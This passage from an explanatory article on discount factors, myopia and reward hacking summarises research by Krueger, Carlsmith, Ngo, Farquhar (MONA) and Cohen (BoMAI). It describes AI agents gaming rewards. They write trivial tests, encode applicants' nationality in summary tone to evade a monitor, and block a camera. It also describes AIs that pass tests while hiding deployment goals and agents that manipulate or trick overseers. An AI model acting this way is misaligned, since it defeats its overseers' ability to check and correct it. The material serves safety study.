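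A value of 0.4 looks extremely impatient, but it applies to a whole attempt, which could initially run to about 16,000 tokens. Spread evenly over that many tokens, it would be a γ of 0.99994 per token. The values in different systems can be compared only alongside the length of a step:

| Agent | One step | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, late in training | 0.13 seconds | 0.99984 | 14 minutes |
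| Simulated robots, a common setting | One control signal | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| Kevin | One attempt | 0.4 | 1.7 attempts |
| Most language models | One token | 1 | The rest of the episode |

### The discounting that code leaves out

PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts a network to make actions with good consequences more likely. If the objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode, γ should affect each adjustment in two ways. It should discount each reward that follows an action by how many steps after the action it arrives. It should also multiply the whole adjustment for an action at step t by γ^t, because all the consequences of that action arrive at least t steps after the start.

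Most code leaves out the second factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined eight algorithms from a popular software library and found that none included it. Only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms mentioned the omission.

Engineers have a practical reason to leave the γᵗ factor out of the policy update. With the factor and γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would count only 0.7% as much as the first action, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of an episode. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with and without the factor on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a value of γ. Even when they scored the agents by discounted return, the version without the factor did better in eight. They suggest that training on later steps helps the network learn features that are also useful earlier.

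They then reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode, once γ^t had fallen below 5%. Training on the later steps now taught the agent the opposite of what it needed at the start, and the version with the γ^t factor did much better in 10 of the 12 cases.

Nota and Thomas proved that without the factor, the adjustments may not follow the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) of any function. The proof relies on the fact that differentiating a smooth function by one parameter and then another gives the same result in either order. In their example, the two results differ by an amount proportional to 1−γ, so they match only at γ = 1.

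Researchers have constructed a case where training leads to the worst possible policy. In it, an agent chooses twice between A and B. Its network has a single parameter, so it must choose A with the same probability both times.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2, followed by +100 |
| B | −1 | +2, followed by −100 |

With γ = 0, the written objective counts only the first reward, so the agent should choose A. A is also better without discounting, totalling 99 compared with −99. But when the code leaves out γ^t, the immediate rewards of both choices count equally. B's advantage of 4 in the second choice outweighs A's advantage of 2 in the first, so training pushes the agent towards always choosing B. Nota and Thomas write that similar cases exist in long tasks with a γ of 0.99 or more. They also note that these methods work well in practice, for reasons nobody fully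 understands.

### Applying the theorems to trained agents

The theorems about power-seeking and shutdown mostly concern policies that are optimal for a given γ from every state. The usual code is in one respect closer to this than the written objective is, because it treats each step as a fresh start with the same horizon, whereas the written objective gives almost no weight to decisions late in an episode. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method can still reach the optimal policy if the agent stores a separate rule for every state and knows the environment and the true values. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which use the same parameters for many states.

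If an agent was trained with γ = 0.99, rewards several hundred steps after an action had little direct influence on how training adjusted that action. But the agent may not have learned the optimal policy for γ = 0.99.

The γ = 1 of language-model training also differs from the limit in Turner and colleagues' average-reward results, because those results describe an agent that runs forever and a language model's episodes end. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a reward for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps is a closer match, as are Tarsney's agents, which care only about a final outcome. An agent that maximises reward in the episode has a reason to avoid shutdown before the episode ends, but not afterwards.

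Most language models are trained with γ = 1, so γ^t is always 1 and leaving it out makes no difference. But according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), several implementations leave the final reward undiscounted but use a γ slightly below 1 to reduce noise when estimating how much each token contributed to that reward. The lower γ can also give extra credit to tokens that make a successful response end sooner, although the written objective doesn't reward speed.

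## Why setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopia

Suppose a company scores a recommender system on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The system can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Changing users raises the score only later, so training with γ = 0 should give the system no incentive to do it. Developers would then not need to know in advance which ways of influencing people to forbid.

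Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether setting γ = 0 makes a learner myopic. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve the learner's performance but the learner behaves as if it did not exist. In their tests, γ = 0 often hid such incentives, but other parts of the training process could still lead the learner to act on them. Hiding the incentive to change people's preferences differs from rewarding a system for keeping those preferences fixed, which might lead it to shield people from good arguments.

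### Two tests of myopia

The first test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. In the test, an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
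| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns it 1/2 more on the current step, so the optimal policy at γ = 0 is always to defect. But always defecting earns −1/2 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. Cooperating becomes optimal once γ is above 0.5. A learner trained with γ = 0 fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because it is giving up present reward to get more later.

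In the second test, a program repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that both average 0, and training penalises its squared error. The best forecast is 0 for both. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, this forecast also lowers the next step's expected error by 1. A program fails the test to the extent that it makes the worse forecast now to get an easier target later.

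### Copying the better performers

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost always passed both tests. In the game, they used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to adjust a single number that set the probability of defecting. At any given probability, each move is independent of the last. Past cooperation therefore raises the average reward for defecting and cooperating equally, so the immediate advantage of defecting determines what the agent learns.

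Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After each interval of T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters every learner's settings. In these tests, Krueger and colleagues ranked learners by their results on the last step of the interval. Each learner still made its own updates with γ = 0.

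With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests. They failed more often when the population was larger (it ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners in the game) and when the intervals were shorter. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate often, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. After ten steps, a learner that has always cooperated scores 0 on the last step, and one that has always defected scores −1/2. The copying therefore favours the cooperator, although the inner training pushes every learner towards defecting.

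### Longer selection and correlated moves

The outer loop can favour cooperation because it selects over several steps, but this doesn't explain why learners also cooperated when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperation is also favoured because a learner's present move tends to resemble its previous one, so learners that cooperate now are more likely to be benefiting from having cooperated before.

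They give the example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the new copy also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector now earns −1/2. If the loop copies the new defector over the original one, both earn −1/2 at the following step while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the copying favours cooperation from then on.

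The researchers ran control experiments to isolate each cause. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was more than 1, so selection over more than one step is enough to produce it.

The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, which here estimates each action's value as the average reward that action has earned so far. The agent took the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. In three of the five runs shown in the paper's main text, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Some agents were still doing so after 50,000 steps.

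In the runs that failed, the agent's estimates for both actions were about −0.07 because it was comparing cooperation in mostly good situations with defection in mostly bad ones. Cooperating earns −1 after a defection and 0 after a cooperation, so an average of −0.07 means about 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection. Defecting earns −1/2 after a defection and 1/2 after a cooperation, so the same average means about 57% of defections followed another defection. These percentages imply that the agent cooperated about 86% of the time, which fits the observed range.

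Whenever a few successful defections raise the agent's estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. Each further defection earns −1/2, so the estimate for defecting soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

This failure depended on an unusual starting point. The researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −1/2, and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Of 30 agents started this way, 10 cooperated most of the time, while agents without this kind of start always learned to defect.

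*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that similar cycles can arise between two separate learners. In its game, two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, yet Q-learning programs with no memory of past moves often cooperated when g was high.

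Banchio and Mantegazza proved that players that start with identical estimates can sustain cooperation only if the rate of random exploration is below 1 − √((2−g)/g), which is 67% at g = 1.8. The formula doesn't contain γ. Their simulations used γ = 0.9, but the algorithm adds the same estimate of future value to both actions, so γ doesn't directly favour either. The cycles disappear if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, because its estimates of rarely chosen actions then don't stay outdated.

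### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the situation of the next learner to arrive, and gains no advantage over it. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same environment before the next round.

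Context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, for example, cooperation still made up as much as 20% of moves. In the Q-learning experiment, no agent cooperated most of the time under context swapping, so the method also counteracted the correlation between present and past moves.

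The method didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news website with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived and a small neural network chose an article to put at the top of the page. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in similar ones. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Training rewarded the network only for predicting the user's next click.

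The researchers compared 20 runs with population-based training and 20 without it, using 20 learners and an interval of ten steps. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner. It also sped up changes in the mix of users and in their interests, and increased the total change in their interests. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

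More accurate systems might change their users more for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners from population-based training changed users more than ordinary learners did, but at low accuracy they changed them less. This suggests the outer loop favoured changing users only once the learners were fairly good at prediction. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real website. The main result also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

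Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes when the researchers combined it with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the website develop different audiences. A learner that has adapted to one audience may then do badly with the next.

### Selection by developers

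Engineers may call one conversation or one day of work an episode, but what happens afterwards may still affect training. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the unit that engineers choose from the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. For example, suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and developers keep the one that does best in the last game. If agents could do better in the last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour agents that did so, even if each game were a separate episode for the learning algorithm.

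Developers make similar selections when they try several training methods and keep the models they like best. Carlsmith thinks this selection pressure is much weaker than gradient descent, which adjusts the network directly, and can be ignored when estimating how likely training is to produce scheming models.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives developers' choices a larger role. It predicts which motivations an AI will have in deployment by asking whether the behaviour they cause makes them more likely to be kept. Suppose developers test an AI by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants only current reward accepts, and the developers try to remove that tendency. An AI that wants to influence what happens in deployment declines and passes the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that repeatedly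 removing the first kind of AI could leave developers with the second, which is willing to give up present reward and is harder to detect. How strongly this prediction applies depends on how many candidate AIs developers compare and how closely their tests measure what they want.

### Imitated foresight and learned goals

Language models can also acquire far-sighted behaviour by imitation. They learn to predict text written by people who save money, make plans and keep promises, and they may reproduce this behaviour even if nothing in training rewards its consequences. Predicting one token at a time isn't completely myopic either. Carlsmith notes that training encourages transformers, the networks behind most language models, to do computation at one token that also helps with later tokens.

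A model can also learn a goal that covers a longer period than its training did. Suppose training rewards an agent for the number of gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over all time might do just as well in those ten minutes as one whose goal ends with them. As with the agents trained only on 10-step walks, the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns, though a tendency towards simpler goals might.

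Some developers might encourage long-term goals deliberately. A company could reward a model immediately for actions that its managers expect to increase profits years later. If the managers judge well, a model that aims for long-term profit could get the most reward. Carlsmith argues that using short episodes this way makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond its training episodes.

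Even an agent that cares only about the present step might act for the sake of other steps. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes a hypothetical button that gives the agent 1 now but takes 10 from it at every step after the thousandth. If the agent doesn't know which step it is at, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth, pressing the button has a negative expected reward for the present step, so the agent doesn't press it. An agent might also reason that it will probably choose as its earlier selves did, and take its own decision not to press the button as evidence that they didn't press it either. Both arguments require an agent that reasons about its own situation, unlike the learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

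### Tests on transformers

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes trying the past-self game on language models. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. They could instead train the model on the game with γ = 0 and see whether it learned to defect. If it kept cooperating, they would still have to rule out that it was imitating far-sighted people. A commenter on the proposal suggested using an invented language, so the model would have fewer examples to copy.

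Murphy and colleagues (2022) expected language models to become less myopic when developers fine-tune them on ratings of whole responses. To test this, they designed a way to look for steering, in which a model chooses its words partly to influence what comes later. Steering is hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction. For example, if a prompt says that a speaker never gives offence, a good predictor will avoid words that usually lead to an insult, even if it has no goal for the rest of the conversation.

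*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) provides evidence that the horizon of the reward can have the expected effect. The researchers trained transformers to choose actions that gather information before the final result. Transformers rewarded only for the final result behaved much like an optimal long-term planner, while those rewarded at each step for immediate progress behaved more like a rule that looks one step ahead. As the researchers raised γ, so that later progress counted towards earlier actions, the behaviour changed from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the long-term planner at a γ between 0.5 and 0.7.

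The transformers also stayed far-sighted when every step was rewarded in a way that left the best long-term policy unchanged. So an immediate reward can still encourage long-term planning if its size depends on how useful the step is for the final result.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Some researchers propose making myopically trained agents useful for long tasks by having a supervisor approve or disapprove of each action based on its expected consequences. In 2020, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this makes training much harder without clearly improving safety.

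The supervisor has the difficult task of predicting consequences instead of observing them. The developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could reward it for winning. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to judge every move in advance.

Ngo also pointed out that any system of approval has a far-sighted equivalent. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. An agent with discount factor γ will value actions in exactly the same way if its reward is

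R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For example, suppose a supervisor gives a robot 9 points for walking to the kitchen and 10 for then making coffee, which ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent rewards are 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the walk and 10 for the coffee. The same behaviour is optimal in both cases. To predict the supervisor's approval, the myopically trained robot may also have to work out where its actions lead, so myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic thinking.

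Supporters of myopic training hope it will discourage agents from manipulating their supervisors. Ngo gives the example of an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may persuade the supervisor, who then rewards the paragraph that began the plan. Ngo argues that a prediction too vague to persuade the supervisor is probably also too vague to train an AI for complicated work such as building a rocket.

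Ngo accepts that γ matters if an agent can tamper with its own reward. A far-sighted agent would gain by working towards steps with inflated rewards, while a myopic one would have no systematic reason to seek them out. But Ngo thinks an agent is unlikely to discover tampering by accident during training, so the main task is to prevent it from wanting to tamper.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but saw a different advantage. Small mistakes in a reward function can make disastrous behaviour optimal, whereas Shah thinks small mistakes in approval are unlikely to do so. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging its actions would not have approved of this.

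Ngo replied that if a supervisor approves of whatever should lead to more berries, the agent will also learn to gain power as a way of getting berries. Turner objected that a dangerous plan would need many separate approvals that happened to support it. Ngo answered that these approvals wouldn't be independent, because they would all be based on the same expectation about berries. Shah and Ngo thought much of the disagreement was about whether people can judge an action in any way other than by estimating its consequences. Shah also hoped that help from AI could make supervisors more capable than the agent they were training.

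Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, raised an exception to the argument about manipulation. If training rewards an agent for matching what its supervisor would have done, the supervisor never has to judge the consequences of the agent's actions, so manipulation earns no extra reward. Ngo accepted this but doubted that agents trained by imitation could compete with agents trained in other ways.

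Ngo also considered a compromise in which the supervisor watches the whole task before scoring each action. This would make the scores more accurate but would expose the supervisor to any manipulation along the way. The reward for an early action would then depend on its later effects, even with γ set to 0.

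## Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Ngo doubted that judging each action in advance would make agents safer than ordinary training does. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this approach at Google DeepMind. Training optimizes each step only for its own reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

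The method is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Developers usually notice the bad behaviour and then change the reward. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent some reward hacking even when nobody can detect it.

### Hacks that take one step or several

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to get a high reward. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor, which earns nothing, and then do something that the working sensor would have prevented.

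Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can corrupt the evaluation of a later one. A long plan can also lead to situations that no person has seen. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, the rules determine whether a strange plan worked. If the reward is flawed, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

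### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted return. For an action a_i in state s_i, in an episode that ends at step T, this is

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)], summed over j from i+1 to T

MONA replaces the expected sum of future rewards with the overseer's approval, A:

r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i)

Without the approval term, this is ordinary training with γ = 0. The approval term lets the agent learn to work towards distant goals, but only by steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Thornley argued that a useful agent needs some patience, and in MONA this comes from the overseer's judgement.

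Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert from every state if the approval A is the return the expert could expect by taking over after the agent's next action. The agent is also optimal if the expert is.

In the walk-or-stay example, suppose the expert walks to the better spot only from one step away. A MONA agent two steps away will walk, because the expert would finish the journey from the next position. An agent three steps away will stay, because the expert would not continue from two steps away. The agent therefore improves on the expert by looking only one step further ahead.

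### What each agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward included in its objective.

The action at step i affects the state s_i, which affects both the rewards at step i and the next state, s_{i+1}, and so on to the end of the episode. An ordinary agent's objective counts all of these rewards, so it has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i onwards. A MONA agent's actions can still affect later rewards, but its objective doesn't count them, so it has an incentive to control only s_i, the immediate reward and the approval at step i.

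A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later. The theorem covers only the incentives in the objective, so it doesn't rule out pressure from an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' tests, or habits a model learned in earlier training.

### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

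Ten copies of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, with the same rewards for both. The test-quality score served as the approval. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the reward for the program back to the step where the model wrote the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training but did worse on high-quality tests the researchers had kept back.

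Sorting a list takes one short command, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't explain why the model cheated. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, and leaving out the command saved eight characters. Ordinary training found a two-step plan that increased the reward by just 0.016.

### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

In the second experiment, the model first summarised an invented loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. A decision earned 1 if it matched the answer in the data and −1 if it didn't.

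The researchers biased the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision only 70% of the time. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In five runs of each method, MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored close to perfect, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed the same. The ordinary agents had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant.

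The reward for the final decision was enough to produce the hidden signal, even without the monitor's penalty. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded references to nationality, and the agents still encoded nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

A further experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, and ended up bidding like agents trained with MONA.

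### How far ahead the camera agent looks

The third experiment varied the optimization horizon directly. An agent moves on a grid, usually four cells by four, and earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. It loses 0.01 at every step, and the episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver one box. But the agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then deliver both.

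The second box is worth as much as 100 steps of penalties, and an episode lasts only 50 steps. An agent that looks ahead to the end of the episode therefore gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time to deliver both boxes.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, without discounting, and counted rewards only a limited number of steps ahead. For the approval, they calculated the expected reward from each state under a policy that delivers exactly one box. They then added random noise to these values to imitate a less reliable overseer.

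| Approval | Short horizon | Middle range | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Delivers one box | Delivers one box | Blocks the camera |
| Noisy | Often fails | Delivers one box | Blocks the camera |
| None | Fails | Delivers one box | Blocks the camera |

The table simplifies gradual changes, since the agent's behaviour also depended on where it started. With accurate approval, the agent could do the task by looking only one step ahead. As the noise increased, it needed a longer horizon, so the range of useful horizons started at a higher value. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task well without tampering. Very noisy approval was worse than none at preventing tampering, although agents without approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

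At each noise level, agents that tampered had the same approval function as those that didn't, so the difference in behavior came from the horizon. To do the task without tampering, an agent has to look far enough ahead to find the reward for one box, but not far enough to find the extra reward from blocking the camera. In a version with four translucent boxes, where blocking the camera took up to three of them, agents could look further ahead without tampering. Designers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

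A strict horizon limit, unlike a low γ, excludes distant rewards completely, however large they are. But an agent with a limit of 15 steps looks 15 steps ahead from each new position. If it happens to push a box in front of the camera while doing something else, the reward for tampering may then fall within those 15 steps.

Looking further ahead doesn't always bring more reward, as with Samiei and colleagues' two paths. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and then 100, and the other gave −1, 10 and then −100. The strict two-step limit does worse than discounting in this case, because the first path has the higher discounted return at every γ.

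The researchers also trained neural networks on the camera task with PPO. Ordinary training led to tampering, while MONA with accurate approval led to the intended behaviour. When MONA training started with an agent that always tampered, the agent gradually stopped. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to tamper, rather than just keeping agents from discovering how.

### When approval depends on outcomes

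An overseer might try to improve its approval by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a copy of the model that they did not train, letting it make the decision, and using the result as approval for the summary. The hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and the loan decisions depended on nationality again.

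MONA stops an agent from cooperating with its own later steps, but here the agent could get the same benefit by influencing the copy. Ordinary training in the loan task seems to have begun the same way, since the agents' early summaries worked about as well on an untrained model as on the agents themselves. Later, the trained agents became better than the untrained model at reading the hidden signal, which shows that the two steps had become coordinated.

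Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and not say so |
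| Finishes the task itself and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish in the real environment | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The language-model experiments used the second method. In the loan task, a prediction market could fail because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

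### Approval from a learned model

In the camera task, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already avoided tampering. A real overseer would have to base approval on something less reliable. Heath (2026) reproduced the task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and replaced the ideal approval with a learned model.

| | Tampered | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
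| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are weaker confirmation than they appear, because Heath took them from the PPO results that Farquhar and colleagues had released and did not repeat the full training. Heath did rerun the value-iteration version of the task.

The third row comes from new training. Heath fitted two simple classifiers to examples of behaviour, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended result and the other whether it would lead to tampering. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. Heath varied the number of examples (512 or 2,048), the horizon (one step or four) and the method of adjusting the predicted probabilities. Heath also tried noisy and deliberately wrong versions of the ideal approval.

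Frequent tampering did not return in any of the tests with learned approval, but the agents mostly failed at the task. 88% of the time, the best agent neither tampered nor did the task. Its average score, measured by what the designers wanted, was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wanders around for all 50 steps.

Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to tamper. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the tampering back. We therefore can't tell from this result whether learned approval is safe.

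Training a classifier to predict tampering also requires someone to label examples of tampering. MONA is supposed to help when overseers can't recognise a hack, and those are the cases where the labels for this kind of approval model would be hardest to get.

### The size of a step and the cost of caution

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA would not have prevented it. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that the method still helps, because people can judge single actions more easily than long plans and a single action usually does less damage.

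Both reasons depend on what counts as a step. When a step is one message, the overseer can read it before approving it. But if a step is a month of work on a software project, the agent could carry out a long and harmful plan within one step, even though its objective is technically myopic. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, which might be very short for highly capable agents.

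Very short steps also cause problems, so for an agent that operates a computer, Shah suggested allowing perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks, before each judgement. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result, to avoid simple mistakes. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link, they can then approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

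The larger drawback is that the agent misses good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo its famous move, because expert players didn't see the point of it. An agent can win approval for an unfamiliar plan by explaining it, but this also gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the systems of the time didn't need MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

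If the overseer is an AI model, it could perhaps choose the actions directly. A reader of the blog post suggested comparing MONA with this alternative. The reply was that MONA agents improved during training in both language-model experiments, so they learned to outperform the model they started from. This is only partial evidence, since the agents also learned from test results and loan outcomes, and the researchers had deliberately weakened the programmer.

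Another reader compared the agent's steps to generations in an economic model, each of which acts in its own interest and may try to bind the others or undo their work. Shah hoped that the overseer would give the steps a common plan, but agreed that such conflicts could arise if the overseer was bad enough. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also acknowledge that an agent might have goals other than its reward and take a single action that commits its later steps to them. MONA doesn't reward such an action, but can't guarantee that the agent won't take it.

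### An agent that cares only about its present episode

An earlier proposal set the limit at the end of an episode rather than the end of a step. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and every remaining step earns 0.

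BoMAI maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards in its current episode and gives no weight to rewards in later episodes. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the rewards it cares about, so power outside the room is useless to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrast it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans beyond a single episode. AIXI would eventually learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses, and would take control of the key if it could.

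This argument assumes that BoMAI understands its situation correctly. Suppose it believes instead that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this belief fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does, so even a perfect record of accurate predictions wouldn't rule it out. With this belief, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that changes the stored number.

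Cohen and colleagues deal with the problem by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens.

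They assume this is true of every sufficiently accurate model in which outside events could affect the present episode's rewards. They then prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

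The guarantee covers only the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that by the time BoMAI knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans, it would already have learned that an open door means no more reward. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

BoMAI can still plan over many steps inside the room, which MONA is designed to discourage. It could spend an episode winning the operator's trust and then present a convincing but false solution. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure manageable, because a new team could go in and ask for the best argument against the solution. They also think BoMAI couldn't credibly threaten the operator, since the operator could prevent any threatened harm by doing nothing after leaving. But BoMAI gets no more reward once the door opens,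 so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the episode's time limit.

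## Short and long horizons in systems that influence people

A short horizon removes one motive for manipulating people, which is to make them easier to please later. But it can favour flattery and sensational headlines, which please people at once and disappoint them afterwards.

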